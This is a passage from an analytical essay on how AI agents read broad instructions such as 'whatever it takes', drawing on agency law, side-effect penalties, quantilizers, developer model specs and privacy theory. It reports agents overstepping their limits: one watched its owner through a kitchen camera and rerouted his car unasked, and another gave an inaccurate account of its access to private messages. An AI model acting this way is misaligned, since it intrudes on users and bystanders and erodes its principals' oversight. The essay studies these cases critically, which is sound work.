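The weight of 0.05 doesn't need to be very precise. The camera beats the bottle by 0.10 in success but adds 6 units of intrusion, so the agent chooses it only if the weight per unit is below about 0.017. The agent chooses the bottle between that figure and 0.10, the request to report back between 0.10 and 0.15, and the plain reminder above 0.15. A designer could therefore badly misjudge how much a user minds intrusion and still keep the agent from choosing the camera. But the agent does need roughly correct intrusion values in the third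 column, which the literal instruction leaves out.

The table also makes the maximizer look more restrained than it would be, because it assumes that the agent has to choose one of the four means. "Whatever it takes" allows it to use all four together. If they failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.99925. Real failures would be correlated, since a man who ignores a reminder may well ignore the bottle too. But as long as each addition helps even slightly, a score that leaves out the downsides favours adding it.

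### Why "make sure" calls for proof

In the second half of Friedman's instruction, "make sure I drink water" can mean more than "get me to drink water." It can be a more insistent way to ask for the same result, but it can also mean that the agent should find out whether he drank, as when someone asks a friend to make sure the door is locked. On that reading, the agent finishes only when it has good enough evidence that he drank.

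Another invented example puts numbers on this. After sending a reminder, the agent estimates a probability of 0.75 that he drank, and it needs 0.95 before it can treat the matter as settled. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a piece of evidence $e$, where $D$ means that he drank:

$$P(D \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(e \mid D)\,P(D) + P(e \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)}$$

Suppose that the agent asks him and he answers yes. He says yes in 95% of the cases in which he drank and in 30% of those in which he didn't, perhaps to stop the nagging. Then

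$$P(D \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.75}{0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25} \approx 0.90$$

which falls short. A camera shows him drinking in 98% of the true cases and appears to show it in 2% of the false ones:

$$P(D \mid \text{camera}) = \frac{0.98 \times 0.75}{0.98 \times 0.75 + 0.02 \times 0.25} \approx 0.99$$

The camera passes almost entirely because of the times he didn't drink. His word and the camera are about equally good at confirming a drink he took, but his word also confirms many he didn't take. Asking him again helps little, because someone who fibbed the first time will probably fib again.

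An agent that reasons this way watches without any wish to spy, just as a nurse who has to be certain that a patient took a tablet watches him swallow it. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of dangerous AI project a domineering male psychology onto intelligence, when "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He may be right, but an agent can make the calculation above without that psychology.

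The demand for proof requires evidence that doesn't depend on his word, but cameras aren't the only way to get it. A sensor bottle that registers 95% of real drinks would also reach 0.95 if it gave a false reading in no more than 15% of the cases where he didn't drink, such as when he poured the water into the sink. Friedman mentions no sensor bottle, and he had already connected the cameras.

Raising the standard of proof rules out the milder options. At 0.99, the bottle is enough only if it gives false readings in no more than about 3% of cases. At 0.995, the agent has to look through the camera more than once. If the standard is certainty, no amount of looking is enough. Bostrom used this to show that a limited goal can have unlimited consequences. In his example, an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips may always do better, by its own measure, to keep checking the count than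 to stop.

Friedman also needs to drink again each day, so a frame from Monday doesn't show whether he drank on Tuesday. His instruction gave neither an amount nor an end date. An agent that wakes every half-hour, as OpenClaw's does by default, wakes 32 times in a sixteen-hour day, each time without knowing whether he has drunk lately. One check then becomes monitoring without anyone deciding anything further. "One bottle by six o'clock" would have been safer, because after six the agent would have nothing left to do except perhaps confirm that he drank it.

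In Friedman's telling, the agent used his own phrase when it announced that it was "going to watch to make sure you do it". The match may be meaningful, but he was reconstructing both lines from memory and may have created it himself. The announcement also suggests that the camera was useful for more than proof, because the agent told him about it before he got up, and a person who knows that someone will check is more likely to comply. An agent that counts nothing against using a camera therefore has two reasons to use one, since it can help get him to drink and also confirm that he did.

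### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have proposed several changes to the objective that do not require anyone to list every cost. The most developed is a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward at each step of

$$r - \beta\, d(s, s')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state $s$ is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around a vase to save the penalty but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

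Their own measure of distance is relative reachability:

$$d_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \max\{0,\; R(s', z) - R(s, z)\}$$

Here $z$ runs through all $N$ possible states, and $R(s, z)$ is how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $z$. The penalty is thus the average loss of options compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one, which an earlier measure failed to capture. A related measure, attainable utility, replaces the states with $M$ arbitrary goals, each written $g$:

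$$d_{\text{attain}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{g} |V_g(s) - V_g(s')|$$

$V_g(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if $g$ were its goal. The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it.

The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the world as the agent first found it, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by others. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent, the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing its own success. In their example, it rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to be smashed. With this baseline, a hydration agent would gain by letting its owner get thirsty again after it had its reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid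 both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and by including the action's delayed effects. They do not claim to have solved the side-effects problem as a whole.

None of this does much to discourage watching. After capturing a camera frame, the agent can still reach every physical state it could reach before, so relative reachability puts the penalty at about zero. But once he drinks the water, it is gone for good, so the measure would penalize the agent for the result he wanted and hardly at all for watching him.

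A designer could include what the agent has seen in the description of each state. After the first frame, the agent could then never return to a state in which nobody had looked into the kitchen, and the penalty would include that loss. But somebody would still have to think of privacy first, which was the original difficulty. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that such penalties depend on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing.

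Attainable utility does somewhat better, since it would penalize an agent for the ability it gained by acquiring access to a new camera. It would have made less difference to Friedman, who had given the agent access himself. *Be Considerate (2021)* points out that some of this work also considers only how an action affects the agent's own future abilities. An embarrassing picture of a guest changes the guest's situation but not the agent's. Amodei and colleagues thought that avoiding side effects was only a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, since nobody needs protection from a side effect that everyone likes.

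Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed an idealized version in which the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. With a suitably chosen proxy, every gain for the robot also benefits the human. They acknowledged that this is hard to build, since the robot must protect many attributes that nobody has identified to it.

In another version of the model, a human revises the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case, the human can do no better than switch the robot off immediately. The human can do better if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. The human can then keep pointing it at whatever currently matters most and gain at every step. But the model assumes that the human sees everything that has happened so far, which is reasonable for an empty fridge and much less so for a camera check that leaves no trace in the house.

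### Aiming for less than the maximum

Another group of fixes weakens the drive to maximize without changing the goal. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people satisfice, meaning they take an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In a comment under *Superintelligence 12*, one reader cites Simon in urging the group to drop paperclip maximizers altogether.

In the invented table, a rule of "at least 0.80" allows both the bottle and the camera and gives no reason to prefer either, so the agent might settle on whichever it considered first. Lowering the bar to 0.60 also allows the reminder and the request to report back, but it can't exclude the camera, because the most successful option meets any minimum that another option meets. Satisficing helps more with proof. An agent that accepts 0.95 confidence can stop after one frame, whereas one that seeks certainty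 never stops, though even the first agent will have taken that one frame.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what human assistants usually do in the same situation. It ranks those actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Suppose, again with invented figures, that assistants send a reminder 70% of the time, ask for a report 20%, use a sensor bottle 9% and watch by camera 1%. If $q$ is one tenth, the agent picks from the best 10% of that behaviour, so it uses the bottle nine times in ten and the camera once. If $q$ is one hundredth, it always uses the camera.

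A quantilizer guarantees that the average hidden harm it causes is at most $1/q$ times that of ordinary behaviour. Here ordinary behaviour causes 0.46 units of intrusion and the agent's choice causes 2.6, within the limit of 4.6. Unlike the other repairs so far, this one offers its guarantee without anyone having to tell the agent what the harms are.

The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour behind it. Looking through the camera may be normal among people who already watch their homes on their phones, and the agent would then do it often. Repetition is also a problem. If the agent chose afresh at each of 32 daily wake-ups, with a one-in-ten chance of using the camera each time, it would use it at least once on about 97% of days. To avoid this, it would have to choose a plan for the whole day in one draw, and somebody would need to know what ordinary days look like.

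### Doubt about what the user wants

The remaining proposal is to keep the agent uncertain about its objective. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving it a range of possible reward functions, weighted on the assumption that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. They also discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. *AI Safety Gridworlds (2017)* describes a version in which the agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, and reports promising results on toy problems.

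This kind of doubt can make asking worthwhile. Suppose, with the table's numbers and the weight of 0.05, that the agent doesn't know whether its user minds the camera. The camera is worth 0.55 if he minds and 0.95 if he doesn't, while the bottle is worth 0.75 either way. If there is a 30% chance that he minds, choosing the camera without asking is worth 0.83 on average. Asking first and then choosing is worth 0.89 on average, so the agent should ask unless the interruption lowers the value by more than 0.06.

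If the user says "whatever it takes", the agent may take this as strong evidence that he doesn't mind and lower the chance that he does from 30% to 2%. Asking then gains only 0.004, which is hardly worth a message, so the agent chooses the camera again, even though it has followed the method correctly. The result depends on how much a sweeping phrase should count as evidence about something it doesn't mention, and the method doesn't include a rule for that.

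In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still far from modeling people well enough to avoid side effects in general. Language models have since been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people mind, so this repair has benefited more than the others from a decade of progress. It is also the closest to what a considerate human assistant does.

### Language models are not plain maximizers

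All of this assumes an agent that ranks plans by a fixed score and takes the best. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend that assumption for very capable systems. They distinguish objectives that reward outcomes, however the agent achieves them, from objectives that judge the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people. "Whatever it takes" is an objective of the first kind. They acknowledge that such objectives are appealing because someone could ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But they argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind tends to produce a catastrophe because of its competence. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal rearranges the world, while a humanoid robot with an untrained control network falls over and does no harm.

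Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. They model the agent as finding the policy that maximizes its objective, given what it has learned about its environment, and find that limiting its capabilities by the right amount yields good outcomes. A personal agent today is far from this idealized agent. OpenClaw's loop doesn't calculate a hydration score. The model receives Friedman's sentence as text and responds in a way its training made likely. Much of that training consisted of imitating human writing, which is an action-based objective.

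This weakens Bostrom's reply that the machine knows what we meant and pursues the literal goal anyway. His machine has its goal built in, separately from its understanding of people. A language model adopts the goal of hydration only because training made it inclined to do what users ask, and it learned both what users ask for and what they take for granted from the same material. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 12* makes a related point about the order to make ten paperclips and then stop without disturbing the world. If a system cannot understand the second part, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips".

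*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment (2018)* compares instructions to employment contracts, which also leave most things out. Such contracts work because people naturally weigh the costs of doing things their community considers wrong, whether or not the contract mentions them. The paper concludes that AI systems will need technical tools to do the same. Language models have acquired some of this ability from their training. Friedman says his agent had permission to break laws, but he reports that it sent messages and looked through a camera he had connected. An agent that only maximized its goal could have phoned his family, and would have had no reason to stop at "Good job".

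Still, agents may not keep to the limits they have learned, because developers also train them on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, and this rewards whatever gets the result. The phrase "whatever it takes" may also lead a model to relax limits it would otherwise keep. We can work out what the instruction permits from what it leaves out, but we have to measure what agents do when they receive it. Friedman said that people who run agents without permission prompts are "really counting on the model's agentic alignment right now".

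In his second story, the agent redirected his car without any sweeping order, which is another reason to doubt that the phrase "whatever it takes" explains everything. A user who avoids the phrase could still have their car redirected.

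## How an agent should read a broad instruction

An agent told to do "whatever it takes" has to decide what that permits. It can take the words literally, read them as a sensible human assistant who knew the job and the person would, or try to work out what the user would approve of after learning the facts and thinking it over. All three readings allow a reminder to drink water, but they differ on the more surprising parts of Friedman's two stories.

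| | Literal reading | Sensible assistant | What he would endorse on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching him through the camera | Allowed | Ask him first | Perhaps, though many people would refuse |
| Sending the car to a shop | Not allowed, since he gave no order | Suggest the stop | Probably, since he went in and bought the supplement |
| Breaking the law | Allowed | Not allowed, since he was exaggerating | Almost certainly not |

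Reading an instruction literally sometimes allows an agent too much and sometimes too little. An agent asked for a glass of water could break the law to get it. The same agent would not act on "I don't have that", because the words only state a fact, though people often say this to ask for help.

A human assistant who heard "whatever it takes" would probably put a bottle on her employer's desk and nag him. She might also have the login for his cameras because she handles his deliveries, but she would be very unlikely to open the kitchen feed without telling him first. People use the phrase to say how much effort they want, and rarely to settle questions that neither person has thought about.

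Stripe's transcript offers some evidence for the third reading. Friedman's first reaction to both episodes was "Whoa". He then felt he had done a good job by drinking the water, "so that was nice", but added that he didn't know if everyone would want this experience. He seems to have approved of the camera check in his own case, but the agent could not have known beforehand that he would, and people judge a risky choice more kindly once it has turned out well.

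Letting an agent act on its forecast of what someone would think on reflection is also dangerous. A dehydrated man might agree, on reflection, that he ought to drink more water, sleep earlier and give up wine, and an agent could use that to justify running his life. The forecast is safer as a reason to hold back. The agent should not take an action the user would probably object to on reflection, but it can propose one he would probably approve of and let him decide.

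### What a human agent may do

People have long acted for one another on vague instructions, and courts have had to decide which of their acts the instructions covered. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which calls the person who delegates the "principal" and the person who acts the "agent".

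Under Section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both parts depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes when deciding how to act. Lawyers call the unspoken part implied authority, which allows an assistant asked to book a table to give the restaurant a name.

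The section also explains when an agent's understanding is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs, even if the words could cover more. If it doesn't know, it must interpret the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty of loyalty. If the principal speaks unclearly and the agent reasonably misunderstands, the agent did have authority, and the principal must accept the result. OpenAI's Operator would fail this test for buying the $31 eggs, because a reasonable person asked to find cheap eggs would report prices rather than place an order.

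The kitchen camera is harder to judge. By his own account, Friedman never designated the cameras for checking on him, and watching was not necessary, since a reminder or a question might have worked. It might still have been incidental, because an instruction to "make sure" implies some kind of check. That depends on whether Friedman had told the agent that the cameras were for his own viewing. If he had only connected them, the agent had less evidence of how he wanted them used. Even then, the duty of loyalty favours the reading that protects him, so the test supports the camera check only weakly.

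The Restatement gives an agent much less discretion over unlawful acts. Its commentary on section 2.02 lists crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as trespass) among the acts that a reasonable agent should doubt the principal wants, even when the instructions are broad. An explicit order would change little, because an agent's duty to obey under section 8.09 covers only lawful instructions, and under section 7.01 an agent who commits a tort is personally liable even when acting on orders. A human assistant could therefore ignore "just break laws" whether or not Friedman was joking.

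The law also lets a principal who learns the material facts ratify what an agent did without authority, and the act then counts as if he had authorized it from the start. Friedman's trip into Whole Foods looks much like ratification of the detour. That does not make the detour a good decision when the agent took it, because the agent could not count on his approval. But if a principal knows about an agent's habit and lets it continue, the agent may reasonably infer that he accepts it. After Friedman received the snapshot and raised no objection, a second look through the camera would have been easier to justify than the first.

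### Where software differs

None of this binds OpenClaw, because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. In law, the software is not an agent and owes no duty of loyalty. Developers can still use the standard, but they have to build in a substitute for whatever makes people follow it.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt finds that the familiar problems of delegation also apply to AI agents. An AI agent may know things that its user does not, it exercises discretion, and it may not be loyal. Principals normally keep human agents in line by rewarding them, supervising them and taking them to court. Kolt doubts that these methods will be effective against systems that make decisions people can't interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. For example, a human assistant who secretly watched her employer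 would risk her job and perhaps a lawsuit, but a language model has no job or savings to lose.

The phrase "a reasonable person in the agent's position" is also hard to apply. Few human assistants have had access to one man's blood tests, DNA, cameras and car controls while checking on him every half-hour. A court or a model would therefore have little evidence of what is usual in that position.

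Clearer instructions are only a partial remedy, and the economics of contracts explains why. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield point out that even commercial contracts carefully drafted by professionals leave gaps, because the parties can't foresee every event, extra terms take time to write, and a court could not verify some of them. They also consider a human worker in place of the robot that knocks over a vase. His contract doesn't mention vases either, but he walks around the vase because he knows his employer, and if necessary a court, would read that duty into the job.

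Language models picked up many such norms in training, but norms can fill in what an instruction leaves out only where people share them. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't break a vase while carrying out a task. People have no settled custom on whether a man who connects his cameras to software has agreed to let it check what he drinks, and the nearest customs conflict. A home nurse may watch a patient drink, while a security guard who commented on a client's drinking would seem very odd. A model that predicts what people would accept should therefore be sure that they would object to it breaking the law, but unsure whether they would accept it using the camera this way.

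### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Some developers have written rules for filling the gaps in a broad instruction. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an approach that resembles the law of agency. It compares the model to a consultant working under an agreed statement of work, and it allows the model to act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Under a second principle, the model should prefer reversible actions, cause little disruption and disclose anything irreversible.

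OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In a passage of the new text quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. For example, the model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

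One of the Spec's examples closely resembles Friedman's order. As described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user asks the model to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. Customer service says only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

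Limits that the user has agreed to are stricter still. In another Clubic example, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip to London. It must stay within these limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. Thezvi also notes a new rule against getting around a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly.

The Spec is less clear on "whatever it takes" when no lie is involved. The October revision moved the principle on side effects from the top level of authority, which nobody can override in a conversation, to the user level. Thezvi, who regrets the change, explains that a user can override a user-level principle only explicitly, whereas a hint is enough to override weaker defaults. "Whatever it takes" mentions no side effects, so it probably does not count as an explicit override. On that reading, Friedman's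 order would leave the ordinary caution about side effects in place, and he would have had to say something like "use the cameras, I don't mind" to override it. The flight example only partly supports this reading, because the Spec's commitment to honesty could explain the example without any rule on side effects.

The Spec also covers people who use an agent to discipline themselves, as Friedman did. In its example, a user who has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate dessert. The model asks once, and places the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it doesn't ask. Thezvi would like users to be able to make such commitments more binding. OpenAI's choice has an obvious merit for a personal agent with a hydration goal, because "leave me alone today" would override last month's "whatever it takes".

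Friedman's agent probably followed different guidance, because he credited part of the experience to Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models. In January 2026, days before the message about the kitchen, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. The constitution tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the standards a person leaves unstated. When Claude fixes one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should ask in cases of real ambiguity. By the same logic, an agent that noticed a health-food shop on the way home would mention it without changing the route.

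On long tasks, waiting for a person can waste hours, so the constitution says Claude should look for ways to ask its question and keep working meanwhile, or make choices that the user can easily reverse. The best time to stop for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action. If Claude meets an obstacle, it may report that it can't see how to do the task as specified, which Anthropic much prefers to evading a safeguard.

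Thezvi writes that OpenAI's document focuses on rules of action and Anthropic's on character. The two recommend much the same behaviour when a user gives a broad instruction, but neither guarantees that a model will behave that way. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

### When asking is better than acting

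Both companies want their models to ask when in doubt, but an agent that asked about every doubt would be useless. A simple rule weighs the two costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent has misread the user, $L$ the loss if it acts on the wrong reading, and $c$ the cost of interrupting him. The agent should ask when

$$p \cdot L > c$$

or, equivalently, when $p$ is greater than $c/L$. The rule assumes that the user is available and that his answer will settle the matter.

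In the car example, with invented numbers, a question takes 15 seconds of Friedman's time, so $c = 0.25$ minutes. An unwanted detour takes ten minutes, and the agent estimates a 20% chance that he doesn't want to stop. The expected loss from acting without asking is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ minutes, eight times as long as the question takes, so the agent should ask. It could skip the question only if it estimated the chance of a misreading at below 2.5%.

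Now suppose that the agent changes the route and tells him at once, and that he can change it back in 30 seconds. The loss falls to half a minute and the expected loss to $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ minutes. This is less than the loss from asking, so the agent may as well change the route and tell him. Friedman's agent did roughly this. Its change was easy to undo, though rerouting a car without an order looks bold.

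Looking through a camera is different because nobody can undo it. Suppose that being watched without consent would bother a user as much as losing an hour, so that $L = 60$. The threshold is then $0.25/60$, or about 0.4%, so the agent would have to be about 99.6% sure of the user's consent before it could skip the question. Even if "whatever it takes" lowered the chance of an objection to 2%, the expected loss from not asking would be 1.2 minutes, compared with 0.25 minutes for asking. The same 2% made asking hardly worthwhile with the milder numbers used earlier to compare the camera with a sensor bottle, but here the loss from being wrong is 240 times the loss from asking.

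An agent has more reason to ask permission when it will repeat an action. If it asks once whether it may use the cameras to check on its owner, the answer covers every later check, but if it guesses wrong, it will repeat the mistake each time it wakes up. This is also a reason to ask at the start of an open-ended goal, before the agent has settled into a routine.

The rule is weak because the agent estimates $p$ and $L$ itself. If it is overconfident about what the user meant, or doesn't account for people minding cameras, the formula will favor going ahead. Frequent questions also do more harm than the interruptions alone, because people stop reading them, as they do with approval prompts.

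The new Spec gives an example of how to ask well. A user orders chicken pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20, and an old confirmation email mentions a severe peanut allergy that he has never told the model about. The model should find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to ignore the email or to act on it without asking. Thezvi finds the dish an odd choice, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but he agrees with the principle. When a wrong assumption would do little harm, the Spec lets the model proceed without asking first. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) describes a user who wants to compare job offers. The model may rely on his earlier remark that he likes predictable hours, as long as it shows him the assumption and lets him correct it.

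### Whether agents do ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this on coding agents in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They rewrote the descriptions of a standard set of real programming problems to leave out important details. Some agents had only the vague version, while others could also question a simulated user who had the full description. Asking questions raised performance by up to 74% over the agents that could not ask. But the models tended not to ask unless the prompt encouraged them to, and they had trouble telling a vague description from a complete one, which means they estimated $p$ in the formula poorly.

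The models in that study are now old, and the simulated user always answered and never got annoyed. More recent evidence comes from real use. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Current agents evidently do ask, but that figure doesn't measure whether they asked at the right moments, and it comes from the company that makes the product.

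Both results also concern a different kind of doubt from the one in Friedman's kitchen. A programmer's agent asks because it lacks a fact it needs to finish the job. Friedman's agent had what it needed to finish, a clear goal and a working camera, but it didn't have permission. An agent can complete a task without noticing that permission is missing, and one that is good at spotting vague bug reports may be no better at noticing this.

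### Whether Friedman had authorized the camera check

In the agent's defense, Friedman connected the cameras himself, supplied the blood tests, and set the goal, which he stressed with a very broad phrase. "Make sure" implied some checking, and the agent checked with a device he had given it. It told him what it was doing, and he was pleased with the result. An owner who has given instructions like these could reasonably be irritated if the agent asked whether he meant them.

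A user who gives an agent access to a camera has not asked to be watched. A neighbour who holds a spare key for emergencies can get into the kitchen, but she has not been invited in to see what the owner is drinking. Combining a broad goal with broad access doesn't create a specific permission either. If it did, every device a user connected would silently widen every goal he had already set. Someone who set a hydration goal in January and linked his car in February, so that the agent could warm it up on cold mornings, would also have permitted the agent to use the car for the hydration goal.

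The second argument is stronger, mainly because the agent could easily have asked. It was about to write to Friedman anyway, and "May I check on the kitchen camera?" is shorter than the message it sent. Its openness about the camera counts in its favour, but the message began by telling him that it could see him, so it had already looked. By both the law's test and the arithmetic above, the agent took that first look on an unnecessary guess about his wishes. The guess may well have been right, and if the agent had asked, he would quite possibly have agreed and gone to fetch the water. However, his agreement would not have covered anyone else in the kitchen.

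## When an agent's help becomes intrusive

An agent intrudes when it accesses someone's private information, takes up their attention or gets involved in their decisions, against the norms of the setting or without their valid consent. That person may not be the user, and an agent can intrude on someone without overreaching, which means exceeding what its user authorized. Suppose Friedman's agent had asked whether it could use the kitchen camera to check on him, and he had said yes. Each later look would have been within its scope, but the agent could still have intruded on him by checking at two in the morning or by remarking on who had stayed the night.

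Overreach and intrusion often occur together, but either can occur alone:

| | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | A reminder to drink water | A summary of the user's email that includes a friend's account of her illness |
| Not authorized | Setting a computer to mount a new drive at every start | Showing a user's bank balance to colleagues |

Even employees of companies that build agents have run into this. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report on internal posts in which Meta staff described Muse reading chats in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and posting bank balances. Meta called the incidents isolated. An employee who had connected his messages may have authorized the agent to read them, but it is hard to imagine anyone authorizing it to post a bank balance.

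### Information, attention and decisions

Jason Aten, the *Inc.* columnist who says Muse read his text messages without permission, found out when it offered to help with a column. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he was testing Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for trying out agents, and Muse had said it could help him come up with article ideas. While he was texting his podcast co-host about the new iPhones, Muse notified him that the conversation would make a good column and offered to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday, according to Aten's account quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*.

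When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it told him that its Mac app was picking up his notifications and that it had no access to his chat history. He then found that the app had synced his Messages database as far as row 187,462. Meta maintains that he must have switched the access on, but agrees that Muse's explanation was wrong. In NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Meta's David Singleton adds that even a bug in the app could not bypass the permission steps.

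The best outside evidence is a test by Reece (2026), a software developer, in *Muse privacy and trust*. He added code to his own Mac app to see whether it could read the Messages database, and the operating system blocked it because he had not granted the app Full Disk Access. When he tried to get in through another program that had this access, the Mac displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. This makes it likely that Full Disk Access was on, although a test on one developer's machine can't rule out a fault on Aten's. It also doesn't show what Aten understood when he set up the app. TechRadar treats Aten's version as established, and a developer quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, is equally sure that Aten granted the access and won't admit it, but neither has evidence of what Aten clicked.

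If Meta is right, Aten had authorized Muse to read the chat, and the suggestion fitted the kind of help Muse had offered. Muse still intruded on his information, because it used a private chat for his work without his understanding that this could happen. If Aten is right, Muse also overreached.

An agent can also intrude without learning anything. Alex Finn, who runs the AI content company Creator Buddy, says his OpenClaw agent got a phone number overnight from Twilio, which provides phone services to software developers. The agent connected the number to a ChatGPT voice service, waited for him to wake up and called him. "He now won't stop calling me," Finn wrote in a post quoted in NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*. The *Scientific American* reporter's agent also phoned him, but only because he had asked it to. Finn had lost control over when his agent could interrupt him, and a ringing phone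 is harder to ignore than a text.

The story rests on Finn's word. His video shows him talking to the agent by phone while it opens YouTube on his computer, but it doesn't show how the agent got the number or whether he had told it to call. He also sells AI tools, so the attention was useful to him. One person replied that Finn had set up the system to call him and that the result was just "automation + permissions + persistence". If so, the first call may have been within the agent's scope, and the repeated calls were the intrusion.

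Friedman's agent intruded on his decisions when it ordered him to walk to the kitchen. It could have told him that his results suggested dehydration and let him decide what to do. Ordering someone to do something and promising to watch makes refusal slightly unpleasant, even when the only penalty is a scolding. Friedman also couldn't say which of his data had led to the diagnosis. He told the Stripe audience that his DNA didn't show it but "maybe the blood test did". Someone who doesn't know the reasons for an order can't judge whether it is a good one.

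The trip to Whole Foods was more intrusive because the agent changed the route before telling him. In the kitchen, nothing happened until he got up, but in the car he would have had to overrule the agent to go straight home.

### Where the camera frame goes

Friedman already had cameras in his house and could look through them whenever he liked. We need an account of privacy that covers more than secrecy to explain why it matters that the agent looked too.

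Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) that people want information about them to move in the ways the setting leads them to expect. A patient who tells her doctor about a miscarriage expects him to tell a specialist, but not her employer. Telling her employer would break the norm, even though the information is the same.

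Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "in exchange for payment". A flow has contextual integrity if all five match the norms of the setting, and changing just one can violate privacy.

Friedman did not say how his agent interpreted the pictures. If it used a model hosted by an outside company, as OpenClaw users commonly do, and kept notes on the result, the picture would have passed through flows like these:

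| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Terms of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Friedman | Anyone in the kitchen | Live video | He looks when he chooses |
| Camera | Agent on his computer | Anyone in the kitchen | Still frames | The agent looks when it judges that the goal requires it |
| Agent | Company that runs the model | Anyone in the kitchen | Frames, together with the conversation so far | The company's contract with the account holder |
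| Agent | Friedman, through a messaging service | Friedman | A frame of him drinking | Confirmation that he obeyed |
| Agent | Later sessions of the agent | Friedman | Notes on when he drinks | Kept until someone deletes them |

Only the first flow clearly matches what he said the cameras were for. In the next, the agent passes the frame to the model's provider, and the picture leaves the house. This changes the recipient and the terms, so by Nissenbaum's standard it needs a justification that the first flow does not. Friedman's story mentions only himself and the agent, which makes it easy to overlook the company that may have been between them. The provider may handle the picture with great care, but homeowners don't usually expect a kitchen camera to share pictures with a company, and their guests certainly don't.

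The agent's notes are the least visible part of the intrusion. A photograph of a man with a bottle reveals little about his health, but a month of notes on when he drinks, stored alongside his blood tests, is close to a medical record. The agent would have created that record from pictures that nobody regarded as medical.

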